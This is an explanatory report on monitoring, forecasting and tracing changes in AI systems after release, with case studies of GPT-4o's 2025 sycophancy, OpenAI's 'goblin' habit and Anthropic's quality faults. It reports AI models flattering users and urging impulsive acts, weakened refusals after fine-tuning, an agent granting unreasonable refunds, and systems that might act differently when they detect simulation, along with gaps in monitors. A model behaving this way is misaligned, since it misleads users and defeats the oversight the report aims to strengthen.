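The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A ball on hilly ground rolls into one valley or another depending on where it starts, so someone who always releases it on the same slope will find only one valley. An AI system might similarly settle into being a helpful and careful assistant, or into being one that agrees with everything its user says. Feedback from users can make such a state more stable. If people who like flattery stay and reward it while others leave, the assistant gets less and less of the feedback that would correct it.

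Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two copies that diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one copy that settles somewhere new is enough to reveal another end state. To rule out either, researchers would have to account for every state the system could reach. Attackers add to the risk because they can search for the rare series of inputs that pushes a system into a bad state, and the system may stay there after they stop.

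Both obstacles are conjectures about current AI systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them plausible because updates to memory and weights are complicated non-linear processes, but say that only experiments can show how common and severe they are. Some existing results are consistent with the conjectures but don't establish them. When Cao and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning three times, the results varied widely, which shows that chance matters. But three runs can't show whether differences between runs grow exponentially. The customer-service agent that began to grant unreasonable refunds after one good rating seemed to settle into a new stable pattern of behavior, but one short simulation can't show that it would have stayed there.

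### Simulated long use before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting a system learn in a controlled environment before release and observing how it changes. Many copies would each go through a long series of sessions. Evaluators would write some of the inputs, simulated users who react to the system's answers would supply others, and the system could choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning back on.

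A second program could then learn from the records to forecast how a system in a given state will change after particular experiences. Researchers have built one for the simplest case, where a language model's behaviour shifts within a single conversation as evidence accumulates.

Simulated use can reveal problems that no test of the released version would find, such as refusals that weaken after two months of ordinary work. It can also give an upper bound on how common they are. If 1,000 simulated copies all turn out well, then by the rule of three, applied to copies instead of answers, at most about 0.3% of copies should go wrong under the same conditions. With a million users, that could still mean about 3,000 bad copies.

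The limit covers only the simulated conditions and the simulated period. Real users may do things that nobody thought to simulate, and a system that detects the simulation may behave differently in it. Simulation is also expensive. A thousand copies doing 50 tasks a day for 180 simulated days would carry out nine million tasks, and the developer would have to repeat many of these runs after changing how the system learns.

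A developer can make the forecasts easier by changing the system. Some update rules shrink small differences between copies over time. If each update reduced the gap between two copies by 10%, about a tenth of it would be left after 22 updates. A developer could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or pause learning automatically when it becomes hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues list these as promising directions for research but concede that developers would be free to ignore them.

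### Limits on drift

Barez suggests keeping a system within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it moves too far. But it is hard to find a measure of distance that tracks safety.

The easiest thing to measure is how far the weights have moved. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets strict limits on this movement for models in a compressed format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes plus a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Compression rounds the weights, so many slightly different values end up with the same code, much as $4.80 and $5.20 both round to $5. The method lets each weight move only within the range that rounds to its existing code. The limits are therefore known before training starts, and anyone can check that the updated model still rounds to the file the developer released.

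Yet Liu and colleagues state that test results for the released model do not carry over to the updated one. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first of six updates. In another experiment, they forced the weights from a badly failed training run back inside the permitted ranges, but the resulting model was still useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, while usable models in the same experiments scored below 30.

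The alternative is to measure changes in behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that the system refuses. This is closer to what matters, but the developer still notices only the changes it has tests for. Barez hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, but they could easily monitor the wrong one. Monitoring only how well a model recognises harmful requests would have missed the weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues found, because that ability was intact at the end of the request.

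### Provably safe updates

A mathematical guarantee would make forecasting unnecessary. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around a model's current weights within which the model always meets a chosen requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task. Any update that keeps the weights inside that region also keeps the model within the requirement, whatever data the update came from.

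For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, w, and its output must be at least 3 when the input is 10. If w is restricted to values between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 4 and 6, so the whole range is safe. If new training data then pushes w down to 0.2, the output would be 2. The method moves w back to 0.4, the nearest permitted value, which gives an output of 4.

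A real model has a range for each weight, and a program carries the ranges through the network layer by layer to find the worst possible output. It then enlarges the ranges as far as the requirement allows. In symbols, an update method M is safe if, for every new dataset D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where θ stands for the current weights, φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with the correct answer y, and δ is the worst average that the developer will accept. Because the guarantee covers every point in the region, it doesn't matter how sensitive the system is or how many end states it has. Neither of the obstacles to forecasting can break it. It even holds if an attacker chooses the new data.

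However, the guarantee is narrow. E is an average over inputs from the original task, and the developer has to estimate it from independent random samples of that task. If users start asking for something different, the guarantee doesn't apply to those requests. An acceptable average can also hide a rare and disastrous failure. The developer must also be able to score the requirement automatically, which is easy for "classifies this digit correctly" and hard for "never helps to plan a crime".

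The method also becomes less useful as networks get larger. The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, and the gap grows with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network may end up with almost no room to change. The experiments were therefore small. One used a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. In the others, including those with commercial language models, the researchers kept the large model frozen and updated only a small classifier on top, for example to detect hate speech. In those cases, the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task and often learned the new task about as well as methods without a guarantee.

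Safety trades off against learning, because a model confined to too small a region can't learn anything. In one of the experiments with digits, a model confined to its safe region reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the researchers used sample data from the second task to choose a region with room in the directions useful for learning it, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such samples, the best result was 39%. A system that learns from live use has no samples of what its users will teach it next month, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

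### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a practical version of the same problem. If every change to a device needs a new approval, manufacturers will put off improvements, but if no change needs one, the original approval soon means little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this by letting manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply for approval. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

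A plan for software that outlines tumours on scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that its accuracy on a fixed set of images does not fall. This kind of plan works for changes that the manufacturer chooses and can test one at a time. A plan for a general-purpose model is harder to write, and the FDA is still working out its approach to these models. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before approval and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

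The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Before these systems go on the market, providers must check that they meet the Act's requirements, in some cases with the help of an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

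Article 43(4) applies from 2 August 2026, which the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives as the Act's general date of application. This year's amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote a different paragraph of the article, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But they also postponed the requirements that the assessment is supposed to check. These apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those requirements apply, the exemption for learning systems has little practical effect.

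Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards. This raises the question of whether a change that a system learns after release counts as a change in its design.

Advance approval can limit the changes a provider may make without asking again, and it can require tests and a halt to learning when results leave an agreed range. But it covers only changes that somebody anticipated, and it doesn't control what the system will learn. Suppose a provider had approval to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on programming exercises as long as its coding scores stayed up. Tests of coding alone would have missed the weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues found after such training.

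## What developers do not know about their own systems

A developer seeking advance approval can describe only the dangers it knows about. The gap between what it knows and what it would need to know has three causes.

Some facts about a system don't exist until people use it, so nobody can know beforehand everything users will ask of it or what a system that learns will pick up from them. A simulated customer-service agent, for example, began to grant unreasonable refunds after one customer's rating, which no test of the original agent could have included.

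Other people have some of the facts that developers lack. A hospital may notice that a model leaves allergies out of its summaries of patients' notes, but the company that trained the model may never hear about it. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of an image generator. To limit the harm from deepfakes, its developer would need to know how other people have adapted the tool and what incidents followed.

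Developers also don't look for some facts that they could discover with their own staff and computers. They may not have thought of the question, the test may cost too much, or the answer may be unwelcome. Whether a developer has failed to look depends on the methods available. If it could have simulated six months of use and chose not to, it can't say that nobody could have known what the simulation would have shown.

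Policy debates usually concern what developers know that regulators and the public do not. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only AI companies can see their users' conversations, their internal incident reports and the data they use for fine-tuning. But a developer can know more than the regulator and still be unaware of serious faults in its own system. Suppose a system has ten serious faults, and the developer knows of four and the regulator of one. If the developer disclosed everything it knew, the regulator would also know of four, but neither would know of the other six. Disclosure might still help find them, because outsiders with access to the data could look for faults that the developer had not considered.

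### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is much more detailed.

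OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, the engineers combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

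In an invented example, the main training signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and two proposed changes would each shift 15% of the total to the ratings. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, by 0.74 to 0.645, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

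Before release, OpenAI scored the combined model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, the same signal the engineers had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, as they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

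The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The table assigns each failure to one of the three causes.

| Failure | Cause | Reason |
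|---|---|---|
| Changes that looked good separately produced flattery together | Did not look | OpenAI had the combined model and could have tested it for flattery |
| The release process had no test for sycophancy | Did not look | Staff knew of the risk, and the company's own guidelines discourage sycophancy |
| The testers' unease led to no further investigation | Did not look | The warning was vague, but it came from inside the company and OpenAI could have followed it up |
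| OpenAI had not fully recognised how people used ChatGPT for personal advice | Others knew | Users knew what they were asking for, and this use had grown within a year |
| OpenAI did not allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time | Nobody could know before use | Long-term effects appear only with long use, though a longer trial would have shown some of them |

The most serious failures were failures to look for problems, but people disagree about the reason. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) argues that competition for market share pushed OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting results. It also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the episode an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about being useful than about keeping people hooked. OpenAI's accounts can't settle the question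 of motive. The post also misreads the missing test as a sign that OpenAI saw no need to monitor the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI was describing its checks before release, and it caught the problem by monitoring the model afterwards.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to have volunteers try new models before release. The tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but they may not fix it. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and affected the whole industry. The next unwanted trait may also be one that nobody has a test for.

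OpenAI needed two days of general use to recognise that its GPT-4o update flattered users, even though the update was a new version rather than continual learning. A product that released a new checkpoint every five hours would have released nine more in that time, each possibly trained on the reactions of users who enjoyed the flattery.

### Obstacles to monitoring after release

OpenAI had the advantage of running both the model and the app, and the fault was obvious enough that users complained within days. Many systems are harder to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, lists the obstacles. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 with specialists from government, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers. The report is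 a good guide to the problems practitioners run into, but it does not measure how common each one is.

Drift is hard to detect. To know whether a system's answers have become worse, a developer needs correct answers to compare them with, and for live use these often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The developer also needs a baseline, which can move along with the system when developers act on monitoring results more quickly, a case one workshop participant raised. Suppose an alarm sounds when the refusal rate for harmful requests falls more than 5 percentage points below the previous week's. If the rate falls by 2 points every week, the alarm never sounds, yet after six months the rate is 52 points lower. Comparing each week's rate with the rate at release would set off the alarm in the third week.

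User feedback is a poor sample because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones respond. Human reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and monitoring agents through long tasks is particularly expensive. There are no agreed standards for what to measure, and some participants warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where the data is easy to get. Others said that companies gain little from reporting incidents and that customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring.

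### Privacy and other companies' products

Much of the evidence about a system never reaches its developer, often for good reasons. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the chain of companies between a model and its users. One company develops the model, another may run it on its own servers, and a third builds the app. Microsoft has hosted a model made by the French company Mistral, and the language-learning app Duolingo has used GPT-4. The app's maker sees what its users do. The host processes the same data, but its customers expect it not to look. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and neither the developer nor a host sees anything.

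*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains why companies in the AI supply chain can't simply share their records. Conversation logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally pass on without consent. Developers often promise business customers confidentiality, and there may be no contract that allows data to be sent back to the developer. Reports of harm have to pass through the same chain, so a user has to recognise the problem and tell the app's maker, who has to verify it and tell the model's developer. If 1,000 people suffer the same harm, one in ten reports it and the app's maker passes on one report in five, the developer hears of 20 cases. If the 1,000 people use 50 different apps, each maker receives about two reports and may see no pattern.

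Developers may know even less about systems that learn after release, because they may be unable to see what those systems have learned. When a coding agent stores its notes on a customer's own servers, the customer holds the only record of what it has learned. The developer cannot find a harmful note by testing the model it supplied.

Anthropic's tool Clio is a partial solution. It summarises patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. But Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that it covered only Anthropic's own app, not Claude used through other companies' software. Summaries also lose detail. Rao and colleagues cite the finding that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended, which matters when the same question could come from a security researcher or a thief. More detail would help the tool find harm but weaken its privacy protection, so some of the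 developer's ignorance is worth accepting.

### Whether developers have reason to look

*The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft law article by Rane, argues that incentives explain why a company leaves out a test it could run on its own model, an omission that privacy can't explain. Ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will fail, because it makes mistakes that a person would not. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian because, according to Rane, its software didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The paradox is that the companies that build these systems could learn much more about such failures but have the least incentive to. A company can launch on time if it never looks for dangers, but if it finds one, it must delay the product, pay to fix it or release it despite the danger.

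Rane imagines a hiring tool that has learned to reject student athletes, red-haired applicants and people from one postcode. Current law protects none of these groups, so the company has no duty to test for such biases and the applicants have no grounds to sue. The pattern could go unnoticed for years. Rane proposes that courts and regulators presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable unless the company shows otherwise, for example by publishing thorough tests or letting independent experts run them.

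Strauss and colleagues offer some evidence that companies neglect high-stakes questions about AI. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. But the figure for the universities was 6%, so commercial motives are probably not the main explanation. The count also leaves out unpublished company research, so it is better evidence of what the public can learn than of what companies know.

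OpenAI describes its safety tests for major releases in public documents called system cards, so Rane also overstates the secrecy in claiming that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. The GPT-4o episode supports a narrower complaint, that smaller updates receive less attention. OpenAI expected that update to be subtle, did not announce it in advance and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

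The main objection to the paradox is that companies do have reasons to look for faults, because failures can lose them customers, reputation and money in court. Rane partly agrees, writing that hiding bad results is not good for a company in the long run. Whether a test saves a company money depends on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $50 million of damage. The test prevents $5 million of damage on average, so it is worth running for society. A company that would pay for 10% of the damage saves only $500,000 on average and is better off not testing, while one that would pay for 30% saves $1.5 million and is better off testing.

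That share may be growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over a variety of alleged illegal activities, and it also covers five complaints from private plaintiffs. These are allegations, but defending against them is expensive even for a company that wins. Embarrassment also pushes companies to act. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days and publicly committed to new tests.

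But these pressures work best against harm that people notice and can blame on the product. Flattery pleases many customers, at least at first, and rejected applicants can't complain about a bias they never hear of. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress in monitoring only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback to train their models. That supports the view that companies respond to incentives but is not very reassuring, because feedback of this kind helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

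Liability can also discourage openness, because a company that shares its records may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that give researchers access for this reason. The paradox is therefore most convincing for harm that is subtle, widely spread or pleasant to the user. The objection is stronger for a self-driving car that hits someone in the street, because the company can expect lawsuits and bad publicity if it fails to look for such dangers.

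### Incident reporting

A common proposal is to collect reports of harm in one place, as regulators do for medicines and air accidents. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that this would let governments and companies learn from real use, and that a reporting system could start small. In medicine, reports from doctors help the FDA decide when a drug needs a new warning or should leave the market. According to Stein and colleagues, investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. They add that reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

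Pratt and Tanjaya found no systematic reporting of AI incidents to an outside body as of November 2024. Public databases existed, but they relied on volunteers and news coverage, and each had its own criteria. Such collections can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. If one assistant has a hundred reports and another has ten, it is hard to tell which is safer without knowing how many people use each.

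Reporting is most useful when users or customers know something the developer does not. It can also reveal failures that nobody could have predicted, but only after they have harmed someone. It does not force a company to run tests, though a file of similar complaints makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know.

The biggest weakness of incident reporting is that somebody has to recognise the harm. NTIA notes that people affected by an AI system may not know that one is involved. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually gets the same email as any other rejected applicant and has nothing to report. People who know they are using AI can miss the harm too. Someone who leaves a job after a chatbot praises a bad business plan may blame the economy when the business fails.

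Even a well-informed person may have no way to tell that an update has harmed them. Suppose an update to a hiring tool reduces the share of older applicants who get an interview from 10% to 8%. Among 1,000 older applicants, 20 lose an interview they would have had before the update. Another 900 would have been rejected anyway, and none of the 920 rejected applicants can tell which group they belong to. The harm can be detected only by comparing the interview rates before and after the update.

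The employer can make that comparison because it knows it uses the tool and has records of all its applicants. The company using the system should therefore have the duty to check results for this kind of harm and report them. To connect a change in the results to an update, the company would also need to know when the developer changed the tool, and developers do not always announce changes.

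## Traceability: finding which change caused a failure

Suppose an employer finds from its records that its hiring tool began rejecting more older applicants in May. The developer may have released a new model that month, reworded the tool's instructions or changed how it reads CVs. Or the tool may have stayed the same while different people applied. To tell these possibilities apart, the employer needs traceability, the ability to establish which version, change or experience caused a harm.

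Traceability is easy to confuse with explainability and accountability. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes explainability as whether people can understand the logic of a system's decision, and accountability as who bears responsibility for it. The explanation for an applicant's low score might be that she graduated in 1989, but that doesn't show which update made graduation dates matter to the tool's scoring. The employer might also trace the fault to an update without understanding how the update had this effect, or knowing whether the employer or the developer is responsible. But *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that legal and policy scholars regard traceability as a key means of holding people to account, because it links an outcome to design choices, data and the people responsible for them.

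An investigator has to find out which version was running, which change caused the failure and, if the system learns from use, which experience led to that change. Tracing a change to particular data or experiences requires its own methods, but even the version and the change can be hard to identify.

### Which version was running

A version includes a model's weights and the instructions, safety filters and search tools around the model. If the system keeps notes, the version also includes those notes as they stood at the time.

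Outsiders can seldom get the information they need to trace a failure to a particular change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. None of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the system it serves is the one described in its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, gives test results for "gpt-5-thinking" but does not say which dated version produced them.

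These findings concern public information, and the companies may keep much better records internally. One researcher did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

Outsiders can detect some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for one token and records the probabilities it assigns. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the weights or the software have changed. The method can show roughly when something changed but not what it was. Hourly checks of 189 access points over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies the researchers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details.

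Better version records are possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code. Customers can still use the old versions.

### The rerun test

The basic test of whether a change caused a failure is to rerun the same case without that change. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this test to single steps in an agent's work. A step counts as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything that follows changes the outcome. An investigator can test an update in the same way.

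Because language models choose their words partly at random, one rerun proves little. The investigator has to compare failure rates:

effect of the change = failure rate with it − failure rate without it

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 30 of 100 runs with an update and in 10 of 100 without it. The update raises the deletion rate by 20 percentage points. If it never prevents a deletion, it caused 20 of the 30 deletions, or two thirds. The comparison doesn't show whether a particular customer's deletion was one of those 20.

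With about 60 runs of each version, an investigator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual level of statistical significance. If the update instead raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the investigator needs about 23,500 runs of each for the same chance.

Reading the record of a failed run takes less work than rerunning it with something changed, but it can't replace that test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a reader cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested diagnoses by acting on them. They restored a simulated retailer's back office to its state before a chosen step, replaced one action, and let the same agent finish the job five times. As a control, they also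 replayed the original action five times, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck.

The best of the 13 models asked for diagnoses raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the control did. But five of the 62 failures couldn't be repaired by any of the models, perhaps because no single action would have been enough. Even a successful repair doesn't always identify the original mistake, since a later action can sometimes compensate for it.

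Rerunning a case exactly is difficult. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times with random word choice switched off. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number processed at once affects how the computer rounds its calculations. A small rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that word.

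Restoring a saved copy can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every rerun matched the original run.

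Chance can make an irrelevant step look decisive. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which an agent takes a useless step, then runs a search that largely decides the outcome. If an investigator redoes the useless step and reruns everything after it, the search may return a different result, so the useless step appears to have as much effect as the search. Reusing the original random numbers for the later steps reduces the useless step's measured effect to zero. But in about one run in ten, the search also scores zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel out, so a zero in a single run doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

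Removing changes one at a time can also miss the cause when several changes produce the same failure. If two updates each teach an agent to skip backups, the agent will still skip them when either update is removed, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. To rule this out, the investigator has to test combinations of changes, and ten suspected changes have 1,024 possible combinations.

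For a faithful rerun, an investigator needs records of:

- the exact version, including its instructions, stored memories and surrounding software
- everything the system read, including web pages and files as they stood at the time
- the random numbers it used, and details of the hardware and software that ran it
- every action it took through other software, with a safe substitute for actions such as refunds that nobody should repeat

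### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these mentions were harmless metaphors, and the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

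With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. If an internet trend had caused the increase, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

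OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy instructions. Training had applied the reward only when those instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread within the model and later training may then have reinforced it. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples, so answers that mention goblins can teach the model to mention them more often.

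OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the words the model overused. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, forbade mention of all six creatures.

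There is strong evidence that the reward signal caused the habit, but OpenAI does not report testing this by retraining the model without that signal. Retiring the Nerdy personality tested the effect of its instructions instead. GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less, which shows that the instructions had been prompting many of the mentions. But GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit did not depend on those instructions. Because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, a later model that did not mention goblins would not show which remedy had worked.

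### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August. It eventually found three faults, all in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the search took so long.

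The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, the next ones usually did too, so the fault affected some users repeatedly while others didn't notice it.

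A fault that affects very few requests barely changes the overall figures. Suppose users are unhappy with 5% of normal answers and 50% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, users are unhappy with 5.36% of all answers, and the rise from 5% is easy to mistake for noise. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 12.2%.

The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed that change on 2 September.

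A workaround had been hiding the third bug. In December 2024, engineers found that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added the workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the underlying problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

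Under the rerun test, the rewrite counts as the cause of this failure, because reversing it restored good answers. But the defect in the shortcut predated the rewrite and would have remained, so Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the rewrite there only as a precaution.

The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

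InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the programmer Mike Hearn complained about an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such a test could have compared the shortcut's results with the exact calculation. But it would have had to use one of the affected settings, because the shortcut failed only with some models and some sizes of request group.

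### Anthropic's three changes of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product surrounding the model. The model's weights had not changed, although many had suspected the model.

| Dates | Change | Effect |
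|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code's default setting gave the model less time to reason | It seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour | It became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of its messages | It wrote worse code |

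Together, the three problems looked like one general and inconsistent decline. Users who often returned to old sessions would have had the first two problems at the same time from 26 March to 7 April, while users who never did would not have had the second. None of the three was active for a few days after 10 April, and then quality fell again.

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the company's internal version handled messages. The other changed how the model's reasoning appeared on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

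Anthropic used a version of the rerun test for the length limit. Engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a wider range of tests than before release. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Testing the older model mattered because the length limit and Opus 4.7 were released on the same day, so comparing the product before and after that day would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

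Some customers had investigated for themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files showing that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report on the same data posted on GitHub by benvanik, links the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this update affected only the display.

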